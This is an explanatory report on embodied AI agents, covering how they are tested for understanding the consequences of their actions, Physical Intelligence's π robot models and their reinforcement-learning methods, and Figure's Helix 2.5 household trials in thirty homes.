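# Embodied AI agents: how well they act and understand the results, and what to expect by 2028

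## What an embodied agent is and how its understanding is tested

An embodied agent is an AI system that perceives and acts on a physical or simulated environment through a body, such as a robot arm, a humanoid, a car or a video game character. Unlike a chatbot, its output is movement. Physical mistakes, such as dropping a glass, can be harder to undo than errors in text.

Engineers long built these machines from separate programs for recognising objects, planning a path and driving the motors. Many laboratories have recently turned to large neural networks that learn from demonstrations, which are recorded examples of a task, often made by a person steering the robot remotely. Such recordings are scarce. Karcini, Mehrban and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Need More Than VLAs & World Models*, point out that video of people handling objects is abundant but lacks the motor commands a robot would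 need to copy them. Open X-Embodiment, which combines recordings from many laboratories, holds a little over a million from 22 kinds of robot, a tiny amount compared with the text that language models learn from. It is still unclear how far an agent trained this way understands the results of its actions and how far it repeats motions that worked before.

### The loop

Suppose someone tells a robot to put a cup in a closed cabinet. *Agentic Robotics* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses this example throughout. The robot first observes the scene through its cameras and the position of its arm through sensors in its joints. The instruction does not mention the door, but the door has to be open before the cup can go in, so the robot decides to open it first. It acts by pulling the handle, then observes again. If the door opened, it can reach for the cup, but if the gripper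 slid off the handle, it has to pull again. The cup may also slip on the way to the cabinet, and then the robot's plan no longer works.

An agent's policy is the function that turns its observations and goal into actions. An agent runs in a closed loop when it acts, observes the result and decides again, rather than carrying out a fixed plan. Many real systems fall in between because their policies produce action chunks, short sequences of actions that the robot carries out before the next decision. Hu and colleagues describe a failure in which a robot hands over an object before the person is ready because it continues a chunk after the situation has changed.

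The robot also never sees everything. Until the door opens, no camera shows whether the shelf has room, and once the fingers close around the cup they may hide it. The standard name for this is partial observability. Write sₜ for the true state of the world at step t, oₜ for what the sensors return and aₜ for the action. The robot has no access to sₜ. It has only the history hₜ = (o₀, a₀, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), everything it has sensed and done so far. From the history it can form a belief bₜ, which gives each possible state a probability. After each action and each new observation, the belief changes according to one rule:

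bₜ₊₁(s′) ∝ Z(oₜ₊₁ | s′, aₜ) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, aₜ) bₜ(s)

The sum on the right is a prediction. T gives the probability that action aₜ turns state s into state s′, and the sum applies it to every state the robot considers possible. The Z term then corrects the prediction according to how likely the new observation would be if s′ were true. The sign ∝ means the results still need to be scaled to add up to one. Suppose the robot closes its gripper and T gives an 80% chance that it now holds the cup. The camera returns an image of the kind it produces in 90% of successful grasps and 30% of failed ones. The robot's belief that it holds the cup rises to 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.06), or about 92%.

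Calculating this exactly usually takes too much computation, so working robots keep something rougher, such as a map, a list of objects or a store of recent images. The formula is still useful because it separates knowing what an action tends to do (T) from working out what it did (Z). A policy that maps history directly to action may not contain either in a recognisable form.

### Four designs

A vision-language-action model (VLA) maps camera images and an instruction directly to robot actions. Engineers usually start with a model trained on images and text, then train it further on demonstrations, as the company Physical Intelligence did with π0. A plain VLA outputs actions but no prediction of their results.

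A world model predicts how the environment will change, usually given a proposed action. It cannot control a robot by itself, so a planner proposes several sequences of actions, uses the model to predict the result of each, and picks the one predicted to end closest to the goal. Meta's V-JEPA 2 can control a robot arm this way.

A world action model (WAM) is a policy that ties its actions to a prediction of future observations. DreamZero, for example, generates the expected video and the actions together. *From World Models to World Action Models* (Zhang, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) also counts policies that learn to predict video during training but can skip video prediction when the robot runs, although these don't fit the paper's own definition well.

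A reasoning model is a general-purpose language model with vision, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, that plans or controls a robot's actions. It may call the robot's existing skills one by one, write control code or specify the positions the gripper should move to. Other software, sometimes a VLA, then moves the joints.

### Four questions

"Understanding the consequences" becomes testable once it is split into things an observer could check:

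1. Does the agent predict what an action will do?
2. Does it notice what the action did?
3. Does it correct a failure?
4. Does it choose between actions by their expected results?

An agent can pass one of these tests and fail another. A VLA that misses the cup may well correct the error by trying again, without predicting anything, because the new image, with the cup still on the table, resembles the images that preceded a grasp in its demonstrations. A model may also predict accurately while the policy running alongside it doesn't use the prediction.

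An experimenter tests an agent's predictions by comparing them with what its sensors then record. Smooth, realistic video is weak evidence of accurate prediction. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes coherence between frames from consistency in the world they depict. A predicted video of a cup gliding smoothly through a closed door is coherent between frames, but the world it depicts is inconsistent.

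It is harder for a robot than for a program to tell whether an action worked. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a software command returns a code for success or failure, but a gripper that closes may be holding the cup, only its rim, or nothing, and no signal reports which. The researchers' robots therefore use a separate vision model to judge the result. The researchers tested this model on 90 moments from real robot runs, a third of them after a success, a third after a failure and a third in mid-task, and compared its verdicts with those of two people. It was right 93.3% of the time, and every error was a false "success", which can let a robot move on when the action hasn't succeeded.

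Researchers can test whether an agent corrects errors by deliberately disrupting its task. The planner in *From Failures to Supervision* (2026) recovered from 26 of 35 such disruptions, making 24 of those recoveries at its next decision. Hu and colleagues note that some benchmarks start the robot in a state that has already gone wrong, so they don't test whether it notices when something goes wrong.

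Answering the fourth question requires an experiment that removes the expected results and checks whether behaviour changes. SayCan, an early system of this type, multiplied a language model's score for how relevant a skill was by a learned estimate of whether the skill would succeed. Human raters judged 84% of its plans in a mock kitchen successful with the estimate and 67% without it. This is evidence that SayCan chose skills by their expected results, but only in a limited sense, because the estimate covered whether a skill would work and not what state it would leave the kitchen in.

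### Why success does not settle them

A robot that puts the cup away may be doing so from memory, so its success shows only that it can put away that cup. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) tests for memorised behaviour by altering LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks. In the altered versions, VLAs grasped at objects that were no longer there, and one VLA that could carry out two instructions separately failed when they were combined into a single request.

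In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) investigated the cause by running six VLAs on scenes in which the requested object had swapped places with another. Five of them closed the gripper almost exclusively at the object's old location. The sixth, π0.5, reached the moved object in only 42 of 200 attempts, even though its internal attention to the object's name followed the object to its new place. The researchers then blocked the route by which the instruction affects the arm directly, without going through the image. Under a stricter count, this raised correct reaches from 29 to 64. In the original scenes, the same block made almost no difference, and the arm still reached the object in 199 of 200 attempts. The near-perfect score in familiar scenes had hidden a tendency to reach for a remembered location. Failure is also ambiguous evidence about understanding, since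 π0.5 had information about where the object was and still mostly reached elsewhere.

An instruction can have no effect on what an agent does. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) describes a competent policy that had learned to put a named fruit on a plate. When the experimenters named another fruit in the scene instead, the policy still reached for the original one in all ten episodes.

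Weight is closer to what people ordinarily mean by consequences, because anyone lifting a full mug expects it to be heavier than an empty one. Xu (2026), in *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle*, made containers heavier in 23 simulated tasks and signalled the change in words or in the image. Most of the six VLAs lifted the heavier object much as they had lifted the light one, and success fell. In one case, a white mug visibly full of coffee weighed 186.1 grams instead of 16.5 and fell out of π0.5's gripper. Three models did change their motion, but in response to the new wording or pixels, not to the weight. Training in LIBERO could not have taught the models that full mugs are heavier, because it gives every object the same density. The result shows that whatever the models had learned about coffee elsewhere did not carry over to how they moved the arm.

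### The arithmetic of long tasks

Noticing and correcting failures matter most when a task is long. Suppose a task takes twenty steps, the robot gets each one right 95% of the time, and a single failed step ruins the task. The chance of finishing is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If the robot instead notices every failure and retries the failed step once, a step fails only when both attempts fail, with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. Each step then succeeds 99.75% of the time, and the whole task succeeds about 95% of the time, even though the robot is no better at any single attempt.

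The calculation assumes that the robot always knows whether a step succeeded, that steps are independent, and that a failed step can be retried with the same chance of success. Wang and colleagues work out what happens when the judge that decides whether a step succeeded is sometimes wrong. Let p be the chance that a step succeeds and α the chance that the judge is right. The robot repeats a step with probability r = p(1 − α) + (1 − p)α. With one retry allowed, the probability that a step ends in a success the judge accepts is pα(1 + r). For p = 0.95 and α = 0.93, the chance of completing twenty steps this way is about 71%. Much of the loss comes from false alarms, which make the robot redo finished work. With a judge that catches 93% of failures and never raises a false alarm, the chance would be about 89%.

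The assumption that a robot can recover from a failed step is shakier. A cup that rolls off the counter may break, and a robot that repeats the same motion may repeat the same mistake. Hu and colleagues report that 12 of 34 retries ended in verified success in DexHoldem, a test in which a robot hand handles cards and chips at a poker table. Steps also rarely have equal chances of success. *From Dialogue to Execution* (2026) applies the retry formula, with three attempts per step, to a robot task that includes two strawberry insertions, each with a 30% chance of success per attempt. The estimated chance of completing the whole task is about 34%, and it drops to about 6% if someone asks for six strawberries.

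The best evidence on whether failures are independent comes from software agents rather than robots, and it is mixed. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that results on research-engineering tasks fit a constant chance of failure for each minute the task would take a person, so the success rate halves each time task length grows by a fixed amount. In the twenty-step example without retries, the half-life is between 13 and 14 steps. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, ran ten language models through 23,392 attempts and found that the decline varied by type of task. Between the shortest and the longest tasks, the average partial-credit score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering but hardly changed in document processing. They also argue that a confused agent tends to stay confused. If the same is true of robots, retries will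 help less than the formula predicts, because whatever caused the first attempt to fail will still affect the second.

### What the scores count

The success rate is the share of trials in which the agent completed the whole task. A progress score gives partial credit for the stages completed. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) makes the case for progress scores by noting that a policy that completes 90% of a task and one that never moves both have a success rate of 0%. However, a progress score can give most of the credit to a robot that opens the cabinet, lifts the cup and then drops it on the floor. The two measures can also give different comparisons of the same systems. On the long tasks of RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark, the October 2026 leaderboard gave the systems VPP2 and PhysicalRSI progress scores of 56 and 46, though each finished about 37% of the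 tasks.

Progress scores can also reveal a difference between policies in fewer trials, which matters because trials on real robots are slow. Snyder and colleagues put the usual number at 10 to 60. According to *Physical AI* (2026), telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent trials per policy, and an episode of a thousand steps still counts as one trial. A ten-point lead over twenty trials is therefore weak evidence. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) cites a comparison in which graded scores established a gap in 18 trials, while pass-or-fail scores needed 80.

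A "zero-shot" test includes something absent from training, and the result is hard to interpret without knowing what was absent. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) lists 22 ways a test can differ from training, including the lighting, the position of an object, the wording of the instruction, the action required and the robot's own body. In the *HoloBrain-0.5 Technical Report* (2026), "zero-shot" has a narrow meaning. The model had trained on all five test tasks and on the test robot, but never on those tasks with that robot.

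A narrow test can still be hard. In an experiment from *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (2026), policies had seen every object and every region of the table during training, but not every object in every region. They picked the right object 44% of the time on pairings they had seen, but never on new pairings.

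## Physical Intelligence's π models: learning actions from demonstrations and from practice

π0.5, the model that kept reaching for an object's old location in the swapping experiment, belongs to a series of VLAs from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. The first of them, π0, learned its movements by copying demonstrations. Later models also learn from the robot's own attempts, including failed ones, so the series is a useful test of how much a robot gains from data about the results of its actions.

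Google set the pattern for later robot models in July 2023 with RT-2, a language model that could also process images and was trained to output robot actions directly. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, calls this the "GPT-3 moment" of robotics. *RT-2* (2023) aimed to apply knowledge from the web to robot control. A model that has already seen many captioned pictures of cups does not have to learn what a cup looks like from scarce robot recordings. RT-2 output its actions as tokens, the small units language models use to write text. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, found that models of this type struggled with fast, delicate work, and replaced the tokens with a different action generator.

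### From camera image to motor command

π0 starts from PaliGemma, an open vision-language model with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). At each decision it receives two or three camera images, the instruction and the current angles of the robot's joints. A smaller network of 300 million parameters, the action expert, draws on the larger model's processing of these inputs and produces an action chunk of 50 commands. At 50 commands a second, the chunk covers one second of movement. Simple controllers then drive the motors towards each commanded position in turn. On the robots that run π0.5, no other software plans a path or checks for collisions.

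The action expert has to learn from people who do the same thing in different ways. Suppose half the demonstrators reach past a vase on the left and half on the right. A network trained to output the single movement with the smallest average error would send the arm down the middle, into the vase. Flow matching avoids this by starting from random numbers and turning them, in small steps, into one plausible chunk of actions.

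To train the network, the engineers take a chunk A that a demonstrator actually performed and the observation o that preceded it. They draw random noise ε of the same size and a number τ between 0 and 1, and mix the two:

x = τA + (1 − τ)ε

The network sees the mixture x and the observation o, and outputs a direction v. The training loss is

L(θ) = E ‖ v(x, o; θ) − (A − ε) ‖²

The term A − ε is the straight line from the noise to the demonstrated chunk, so it is the direction the network should have given. The double bars and the square measure how far off the network was, added up over every number in the chunk. E is an average over demonstrations, draws of noise and values of τ, and θ stands for the parameters that training adjusts. (Black and colleagues print the target with the opposite sign, ε − A, but under their own rule for running the model that would lead away from the demonstrated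 action.)

When the robot runs, the model starts with pure noise and takes ten steps, each time adding a tenth of the direction v. For example, if a joint's demonstrated position is 0.8 and its random start is −0.4, the correct direction is 1.2, and ten steps of 0.12 lead to 0.8. With the vase, one random start may lead to a path to the left and another to a path to the right.

This loss measures only how closely the network matches the demonstrator's movement. Training does not require the network to predict what the cameras will show afterwards or where the cup will end up, although the network may still learn some information about results.

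Chunks also limit how quickly the robot can react. The later model π0.7 carries out 15 or 25 of the 50 commands in a chunk before it switches to a new one, which takes 0.3 or 0.5 seconds on most of the company's robots. Calculating the new chunk takes 38 to 127 milliseconds, while the arm follows the old one. The engineers therefore simulate delays of up to 240 milliseconds during training, so that the new movement continues smoothly from the old.

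### π0.5 in homes it had never seen

Black and colleagues trained π0 on about 10,000 hours of Physical Intelligence's own recordings, covering 68 tasks and seven robot configurations, and on the Open X-Embodiment dataset. The company tested it mostly in surroundings like those in the recordings. In *π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) tried to get a robot to tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data.

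They had about 400 hours of recordings of mobile robots in about 100 homes. These supplied only 2.4% of the examples in the first stage of training. The rest came from other robots, labelled subtasks and web data such as captioned images. To learn from text and movement together, the model minimises a combined loss:

L = H + α × (flow-matching error)

H is the cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the model gives the correct next token a lower probability. In the first stage, α is 0 and the model outputs everything, including actions, as tokens. In the second stage, the engineers add the action expert and set α to 10.

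Given the instruction "clean the bedroom", π0.5 first writes a subtask such as "pick up the pillow" and then generates an action chunk based on the images and the subtask, but not the original instruction. The action expert therefore cannot detect when the subtask is wrong.

For the main test, the researchers put robots in three real homes and had them place items in a drawer, clothes in a laundry basket and dishes in a sink. Most tasks took two to five minutes. The homes and objects were new to the model, but the kinds of task and the robots were familiar. The researchers ran ten trials of each task and scored the robots' progress. They report consistent success, but average progress scores don't show how often the robots finished a task. Physical Intelligence's announcement, *π0.5* (2025), says the model "often makes mistakes" both in choosing subtasks and in moving.

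The researchers ran two further experiments in mock rooms to find the source of this ability. In the first, they trained versions on data from 3 to 104 locations while holding the number of examples constant. Performance generally rose with the number of locations, and the version trained on 104 did about as well as a control that had also trained on data from the test rooms. In the second, the robot had to move named objects into place. With the full training data, it succeeded with 94% of objects from unfamiliar categories. The figure was 74% without web data and 31% without the recordings of stationary robots in other homes. The full model succeeded with only 83% of objects from familiar categories, so the two sets of objects were probably not equally difficult.

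These are the company's own results, and they seem hard to reconcile with π0.5's failures in the outside tests with swapped objects and a full mug. The company has since described the likely cause of the reaching errors. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, write that if a robot always does the same thing in a given scene, a model trained on the recordings will often ignore the instruction and repeat the usual behaviour. That shortcut works in a narrow set of tabletop scenes, but it is unreliable across recordings from a hundred homes because the sink is in a different place each time. The same architecture can therefore cope with a new kitchen after training on many homes, yet miss a moved object after training on a few tabletop scenes.

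### What copying leaves out

Demonstrations show what a person did in a given situation and how it turned out, but hardly ever what would have happened if the person had acted differently. A robot trained only on firm grips of a cup's handle has no data on what happens when it grips the rim. The demonstrations also don't show which details of the movement matter and which are habit. In the last stage of training π0.5, the engineers even removed the failed robot episodes, along with any over a set length.

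Small errors make this worse. A robot that stops two centimetres short of where the demonstrators would have stopped sees an image slightly unlike any in its training data, so its next movement is likely to be a little further off. Suppose a policy gets 1% of steps wrong in familiar states and, in the worst case, every step after its first error. On average, it will get about 37 steps wrong in a 100-step task and about 114 in a 200-step task. A policy that could recover immediately would average one wrong step in the first task and two in the second.

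Black and colleagues already had a partial remedy in π0. They trained it first on a large, uneven collection of recordings, in which people fumble and recover, and then on carefully chosen demonstrations of each difficult task. They intended the model to imitate the good demonstrations and copy the recoveries when something went wrong. But the people in these recordings were recovering from their own mistakes, and a robot makes different ones. Copying also limits the robot to the demonstrators' pace, and people who steer a robot remotely are often slow.

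### Learning from practice

In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) had the robot attempt the tasks itself and trained it on the results. Their method, RECAP, is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for outcomes. RECAP repeatedly collects attempts, trains a network to judge them and retrains the policy on the judged attempts.

During data collection, the robot works on a task such as folding a shirt, and a person marks each attempt as a success or a failure. In some attempts, an expert watches and takes over the controls when the robot is about to make a serious mistake or needs help recovering from one. Both successful and failed attempts go into the data.

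The judging network is called a value function, V. The robot loses one point at every step, plus a large fixed number of points if the attempt fails. V uses the camera images and the instruction to estimate the total still to come. In an attempt that is going well, this total is minus the number of steps left. In the episodes that Amin and colleagues illustrate, the estimate falls when the robot makes a mistake.

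An action is good if it leaves the robot better off than the value function expected. The measure of this is the advantage:

A = (rₜ + … + rₜ₊₄₉) + V(oₜ₊₅₀) − V(oₜ)

The bracket contains the rewards for the next 50 steps, or one second, and the two V terms are the estimates after and before those steps. Suppose a robot carrying a cup is 200 steps from finishing, so V is −200, and a second later V is −130. The advantage is −50 − 130 + 200 = +20, because the robot covered 70 steps' worth of the task in 50. If the cup had slipped and V had dropped to −260, the advantage would have been −110.

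In the last part of the cycle, RECAP compares each advantage with a threshold, usually set so that about 40% of the practice data lies above it, and adds the text "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" to the model's input. It always labels human corrections as positive. The policy then trains on all the data by ordinary imitation, so it learns what both good and poor actions look like in a given situation. When the robot runs, the input always contains "Advantage: positive".

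The mathematics behind this is short. If π(a | o) is the old policy's probability of action a, and π(a | good, o) its probability among actions with a positive label, the improved policy is

π̂(a | o) ∝ π(a | o) × [π(a | good, o) / π(a | o)]^β

By Bayes' rule, the fraction in brackets is proportional to the chance that action a is good, so the formula shifts probability towards actions that tended to help. With β = 1, the robot's default, it reduces to π(a | good, o). *ExToken* (2026), a study of another way to train VLAs by reinforcement, notes that RECAP can learn from poor attempts without policy gradients, the usual technique for adjusting a policy to earn more reward. Policy gradients need the probability of each action, which flow matching does not readily supply. When Amin and colleagues tried PPO, a common policy-gradient method, on the same shirt-folding data, the resulting policy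 completed far fewer folds per hour than the one trained with RECAP.

### What practice improved

The company tested π∗0.6 on folding laundry, making double espressos with a commercial machine and assembling cardboard boxes. Each task had a time limit, from 200 seconds for an espresso to 600 for a box, and people judged the results. Comparing the final model with the same model before it trained on its own attempts isolates the effect of practice. Practice more than doubled throughput (successes per hour) and cut the failure rate by about half on espresso and on the hardest laundry item, a button-up shirt. The final model succeeded at least 90% of the time on everything except the varied laundry.

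Much of that gain comes from speed. If the failure rate fell from 40% to 20%, the success rate would rise from 60% to 80%, an increase of only a third, so doubling throughput also requires the robot to work much faster.

The model needed more practice with boxes than with T-shirts and shorts. For the clothes, two rounds of 300 unassisted attempts raised throughput by 50% overall. For boxes, each round used 600 unassisted attempts and 360 in which an expert could intervene. Throughput fell after the first round but had doubled by the end of the second.

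The experiment most relevant to mistakes used a single orange T-shirt. The researchers laid it out in a way that often caused the earlier policy to misfold it, and counted a fold as a success only if the collar was centred and facing up. After two rounds of 600 attempts, with no human corrections or new demonstrations, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. Practice provided data on this policy's own errors and their consequences, which the demonstrations lacked.

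Amin and colleagues acknowledge that people still have to label the attempts, intervene and reset the scene. They also describe the robot's exploration as largely greedy, meaning it tries small random variations on what it already does, so it learns little about the results of very different actions. Each test used a version of the model specialised for one task. The tests measured completed tasks and time, so they don't show how often the robot noticed an error and corrected it.

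π∗0.6 also does not use the value function while the robot is working. The function's judgements of past actions have shaped the policy, but nothing compares two possible grips before the hand closes. π∗0.6 therefore chooses actions by their results only as a person with a trained habit does. The habit formed from what worked before, and it can fail when the situation changes.

### π0.7: labelled failures and pictures of the goal

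The next model, π0.7, was released in April 2026 and combines the specialists' skills. It has about 5 billion parameters and trains on good and bad demonstrations, video of people doing tasks, and attempts by earlier models, including π∗0.6's practice attempts. Copying this mixture indiscriminately would produce mediocre behaviour, so Ai and colleagues attach three kinds of additional information to the recordings.

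One is episode metadata, which records how long the task took, how well it was done on a scale from 1 to 5, and whether the robot made a mistake in a given stretch. When the robot runs, the engineers request quality 5, no mistakes and a fast pace. This works much like RECAP's advantage label, except that people rate the quality and mark the mistakes. To test the metadata's value, the researchers trained eight models on the best 30%, 50%, 80% or all of a set of laundry recordings, with and without metadata. The models with metadata kept improving as worse recordings were added, while those without could get worse. On the tasks from the π∗0.6 tests, π0.7 matched the specialists and exceeded their throughput on boxes and varied laundry. It did worse on all these tasks when the researchers left out either the metadata or the earlier models' attempts.

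The second addition, subtask text, lets a person coach the robot through an unfamiliar job. Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 failed when told only to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer. It could do the job when given instructions such as "open the air fryer" and "pick up the sweet potato", although the robot recordings contained no example of that task. The researchers then trained a second model on the coach's instructions, and π0.7 performed about as well when that model replaced the coach.

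The third addition is a set of subgoal images, which show how the scene should look a few seconds later from several of the robot's cameras. A separate world model with 14 billion parameters, nearly three times the size of the policy, generates a new set for each subtask or every four seconds. These images helped most when an instruction conflicted with what robots usually did in the recordings. For example, the recordings included robots moving food from a fridge to a microwave but never the reverse, and the images were critical to success when the researchers asked for the reverse.

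A subgoal image predicts the result of a subtask, not of a particular movement. The world model learned from images of how recorded subtasks ended, and it does not take a proposed action as input. It can generate an image of the cup on the shelf for the policy to aim for, but it cannot predict that a certain grip will let the cup fall. π0.7 also does not generate several futures and choose among them.

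π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks it has trained on, and 60% to 80% of the time on new tasks or familiar tasks with a new robot. The new tasks may not be entirely new, because Ai and colleagues acknowledge that their training data are too large and varied for them to rule out a similar skill under another name.

### Folding shirts with unfamiliar arms

In one test of transfer, the company had its model fold a shirt with a pair of UR5e industrial arms, which are longer and much heavier than the arms on which it had recorded laundry folding. No one had recorded any folding on the UR5e pair. For comparison, the researchers recruited ten of their most experienced operators, who had steered robots for an average of 375 hours but had never folded a shirt with these arms. Each operator made three attempts without practice. The shirt started flat on the table, and the time limit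 and scoring were the same for people and model.

| | Progress score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Expert operators | 90.9% | 80.6% |
| π0.7 with subgoal images | 85.6% | 80% |

With 30 human attempts, the margin of error is roughly 14 percentage points either way, so the test shows that the two were comparable but not that they were equal. (No whole number of successes out of 30 gives 80.6%, so the published count must differ slightly from the design.) The operators were also working through an unfamiliar and clumsy machine, so the test doesn't measure how the robot compares with a person folding a shirt by hand.

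On the lighter arms, operators usually tilted the gripper to press the cloth against the table. On the UR5e arms, π0.7 approached from straight above, which suits their shape better, so it was not simply replaying the recorded motion. It may have worked out a grip for the UR5e arms from its general training, or borrowed one from other tasks recorded on them, since the data included UR5e arms packing bags and stacking containers. This experiment cannot show which happened. Either ability would be useful, but only the first would suggest that the model had some understanding of how a different body changes the result of a movement.

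### Customers and outside testers

On 13 October 2026 Physical Intelligence opened a test version of a service that lets other firms use its models. A customer uploads demonstrations, adapts a π model to them and runs it over the internet. The company's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a wheel loader filling a dump truck in Utah with no one inside, and a robot that smooths the edges of parts for its own assembly, using a model its makers had refined for four days. It gives no success rates and mentions that some customers had trouble with network connections.

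According to the announcement, developers also improve these systems by collecting demonstrations, training a model, testing it and using the failures to decide what to record next. This is a way of learning from consequences, but people have to diagnose the failures. In March 2026, the company announced a faster method that improves precise movements with a few hours of practice. At the end of October, Physical Intelligence still listed π0.7 as its newest numbered model.

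All the figures here for π∗0.6 and π0.7 come from the company's own tests. Outside researchers have been able to examine π0 and π0.5 more closely because the company released both openly. They have since run π0.5 under reasoning models and entered it in RoboDojo. The company also has no revenue yet, so sales can't serve as an independent check. *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (Dina, 2026) reported on 28 October that the company was seeking at least $1 billion from investors.

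## Figure's Helix 2.5: chores in thirty unfamiliar homes

The progress scores for π0.5 in unfamiliar homes don't show how often the robot finished a job. On 17 September 2026, Figure, a Californian company whose earlier humanoid robots moved parts in a BMW factory, published the results of a stricter test that counted only completed tasks. Its robots tidied toys, folded towels and made beds in 30 rented homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Using a new model, Helix 2.5, they succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%. A version that skipped pretraining, the broad first stage of training, on recordings of human behaviour succeeded about 9% of the time. Salvador (2026) points out in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that even 56% is too low for dependable housework, and Figure cautions that it has not solved general humanoid robotics.

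### What was new and what counted

The homes and objects were new to the robots, but Figure had demonstrated the same or similar chores before. *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry* showed towel folding, *Helix 02 Living Room Tidy* showed a task close to toy tidying, and *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy* showed two robots making a bed. For the new test, Figure's engineers took one pretrained model and trained it further on each chore, using data from outside the 30 homes. The three resulting specialised policies stayed fixed across all the homes. The first Helix model, according to Figure's *Helix*, used a single set of parameters for every task, with no task-specific training.

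Park (2026) describes the test procedure in *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*, a Korean summary of Figure's write-up. Figure set aside the test toys, towels and bedding beforehand. An AI model checked that none of them appeared in the data for the three chores, and people reviewed its findings. The sofas, beds and folding surfaces were those already in each home. Before a trial, staff scattered toys over the floor and furniture, dropped crumpled towels or messed up the bed. They followed the same procedure for both versions of the model. If a person had to step in for safety, the trial ended as a failure.

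| Chore | Success required | Time limit | Without human data | With human data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying toys | All 13 to 15 toys in the basket | 1 minute per toy | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Folding towels | All four towels folded and in the basket | 3 minutes per towel | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Making the bed | Both pillows and both duvet corners at the head, duvet flat | 1 minute per pillow and per side of the duvet | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
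| Total | | | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

(Figure's text gives 9% for the version without human data, but its own counts come to 8.3%.)

These rules make the scores lower than someone watching one towel being folded might expect. Suppose a typical toy trial has 14 equally hard toys, and success with one doesn't affect success with another. A 40% chance of collecting them all then means about a 94% chance for each toy, while the weaker version's 5% means about 81%. So a moderate gain per toy multiplies the rate of full success by eight. For towels, the same calculation gives a rise from about 54% to 89% per towel. Toy tidying has the lowest score in the table, probably because it has the most chances to go wrong.

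The 48-point gap between the two versions is too large to be explained by chance. If all 420 trials were independent, the margin of error on the 56% would be about five percentage points either way. The true margin is wider, because each home had 14 trials on average and a low sofa or a slippery table would affect several of them.

Bias is harder to rule out. Articles from two competing Chinese technology sites, 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) and 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026), describe the evaluation as blind, but neither explains who was blinded to what. The person who decides when to stop a robot for safety has the most influence on the result, so that person should not know which version is running. Even then, they may soon recognize a version that fails more than nine times in ten.

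### Three layers, from scene to balance

A humanoid reaching for a toy has to stay upright as its arm shifts its weight. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes the previous model, a VLA with three layers that run at different speeds.

The slowest layer, System 2, interprets the scene and the instruction and sets the order of behaviours, such as walking to the dishwasher, then opening it. It passes its goals to the next layer as latents, which are lists of numbers that layer learned to interpret in training.

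System 1 turns those goals into a target for every joint, from the legs to the individual fingers, 200 times a second. It uses images from cameras in the head and palms, the positions of the joints, and readings from fingertip sensors that can detect a force of about three grams. The palm cameras help when the robot's hand blocks the view of an object from its head.

System 0 runs 1,000 times a second, so it can adjust the body about five times for each new set of targets. It is a small network of 10 million parameters that replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. It takes in the state of the joints and the motion of the body and sends commands to the motors. Figure trained it to reproduce more than 1,000 hours of human movement, adapted to the robot's joints, in over 200,000 parallel simulations. The engineers varied the physical conditions between simulations so the network would also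 work on a real floor.

Each layer can correct a different kind of mistake. System 0 can steady the robot within milliseconds, but it receives no camera images, so it cannot detect that a towel has slid off the table, and the layers above have to correct that. In Figure's main demonstration, Helix 02 spent four minutes unloading and reloading a dishwasher, performing 61 actions in the right order, and closed a drawer with its hip when its hands were full. Figure gave no success rate for the task.

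The main reported changes in Helix 2.5 are in its training. Helix 02 started from a ready-made vision-language model, as π0 did, and learned its chores from data recorded where it would work. Helix 2.5 started from random parameters and pretrained only on Index, Figure's collection of human recordings, so it did not benefit from captioned web images as Helix 02 had. Figure compared it with a Helix 02 policy for the same task. According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, an account from Tencent's technology desk, Helix 2.5 reached a similar success rate with half as much task data, in homes where nobody had recorded anything.

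### The missing data

Language models could learn from text that people had already written, but no comparable archive exists of what hands do and feel while they work. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated in 2025 that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model, and said robotics has a 100,000-year data gap. He proposed narrowing the gap by first making robots useful through conventional engineering, so that they could collect data while doing paid work.

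Figure pays people to film themselves instead. *Introducing Index* says that the company first tried to buy data, but sellers could not supply enough of the variety and quality it wanted. It then quietly ran an app for four months where people upload videos of chores and jobs, from making beds to changing a car's oil. By late August 2026, users had uploaded more than 16 million videos and earned $15 million. Every 1,000 hours of recordings contain 373 different tasks, 1,146 handled objects and 116 environments.

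Software then removes poor-quality videos, and analysts check samples for users trying to cheat the filters. Next, the software converts each segment into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises its content, and discards segments too similar to those already accepted. It rebalances the rest so that common tasks don't crowd out rare ones, and finally writes captions at several levels of detail.

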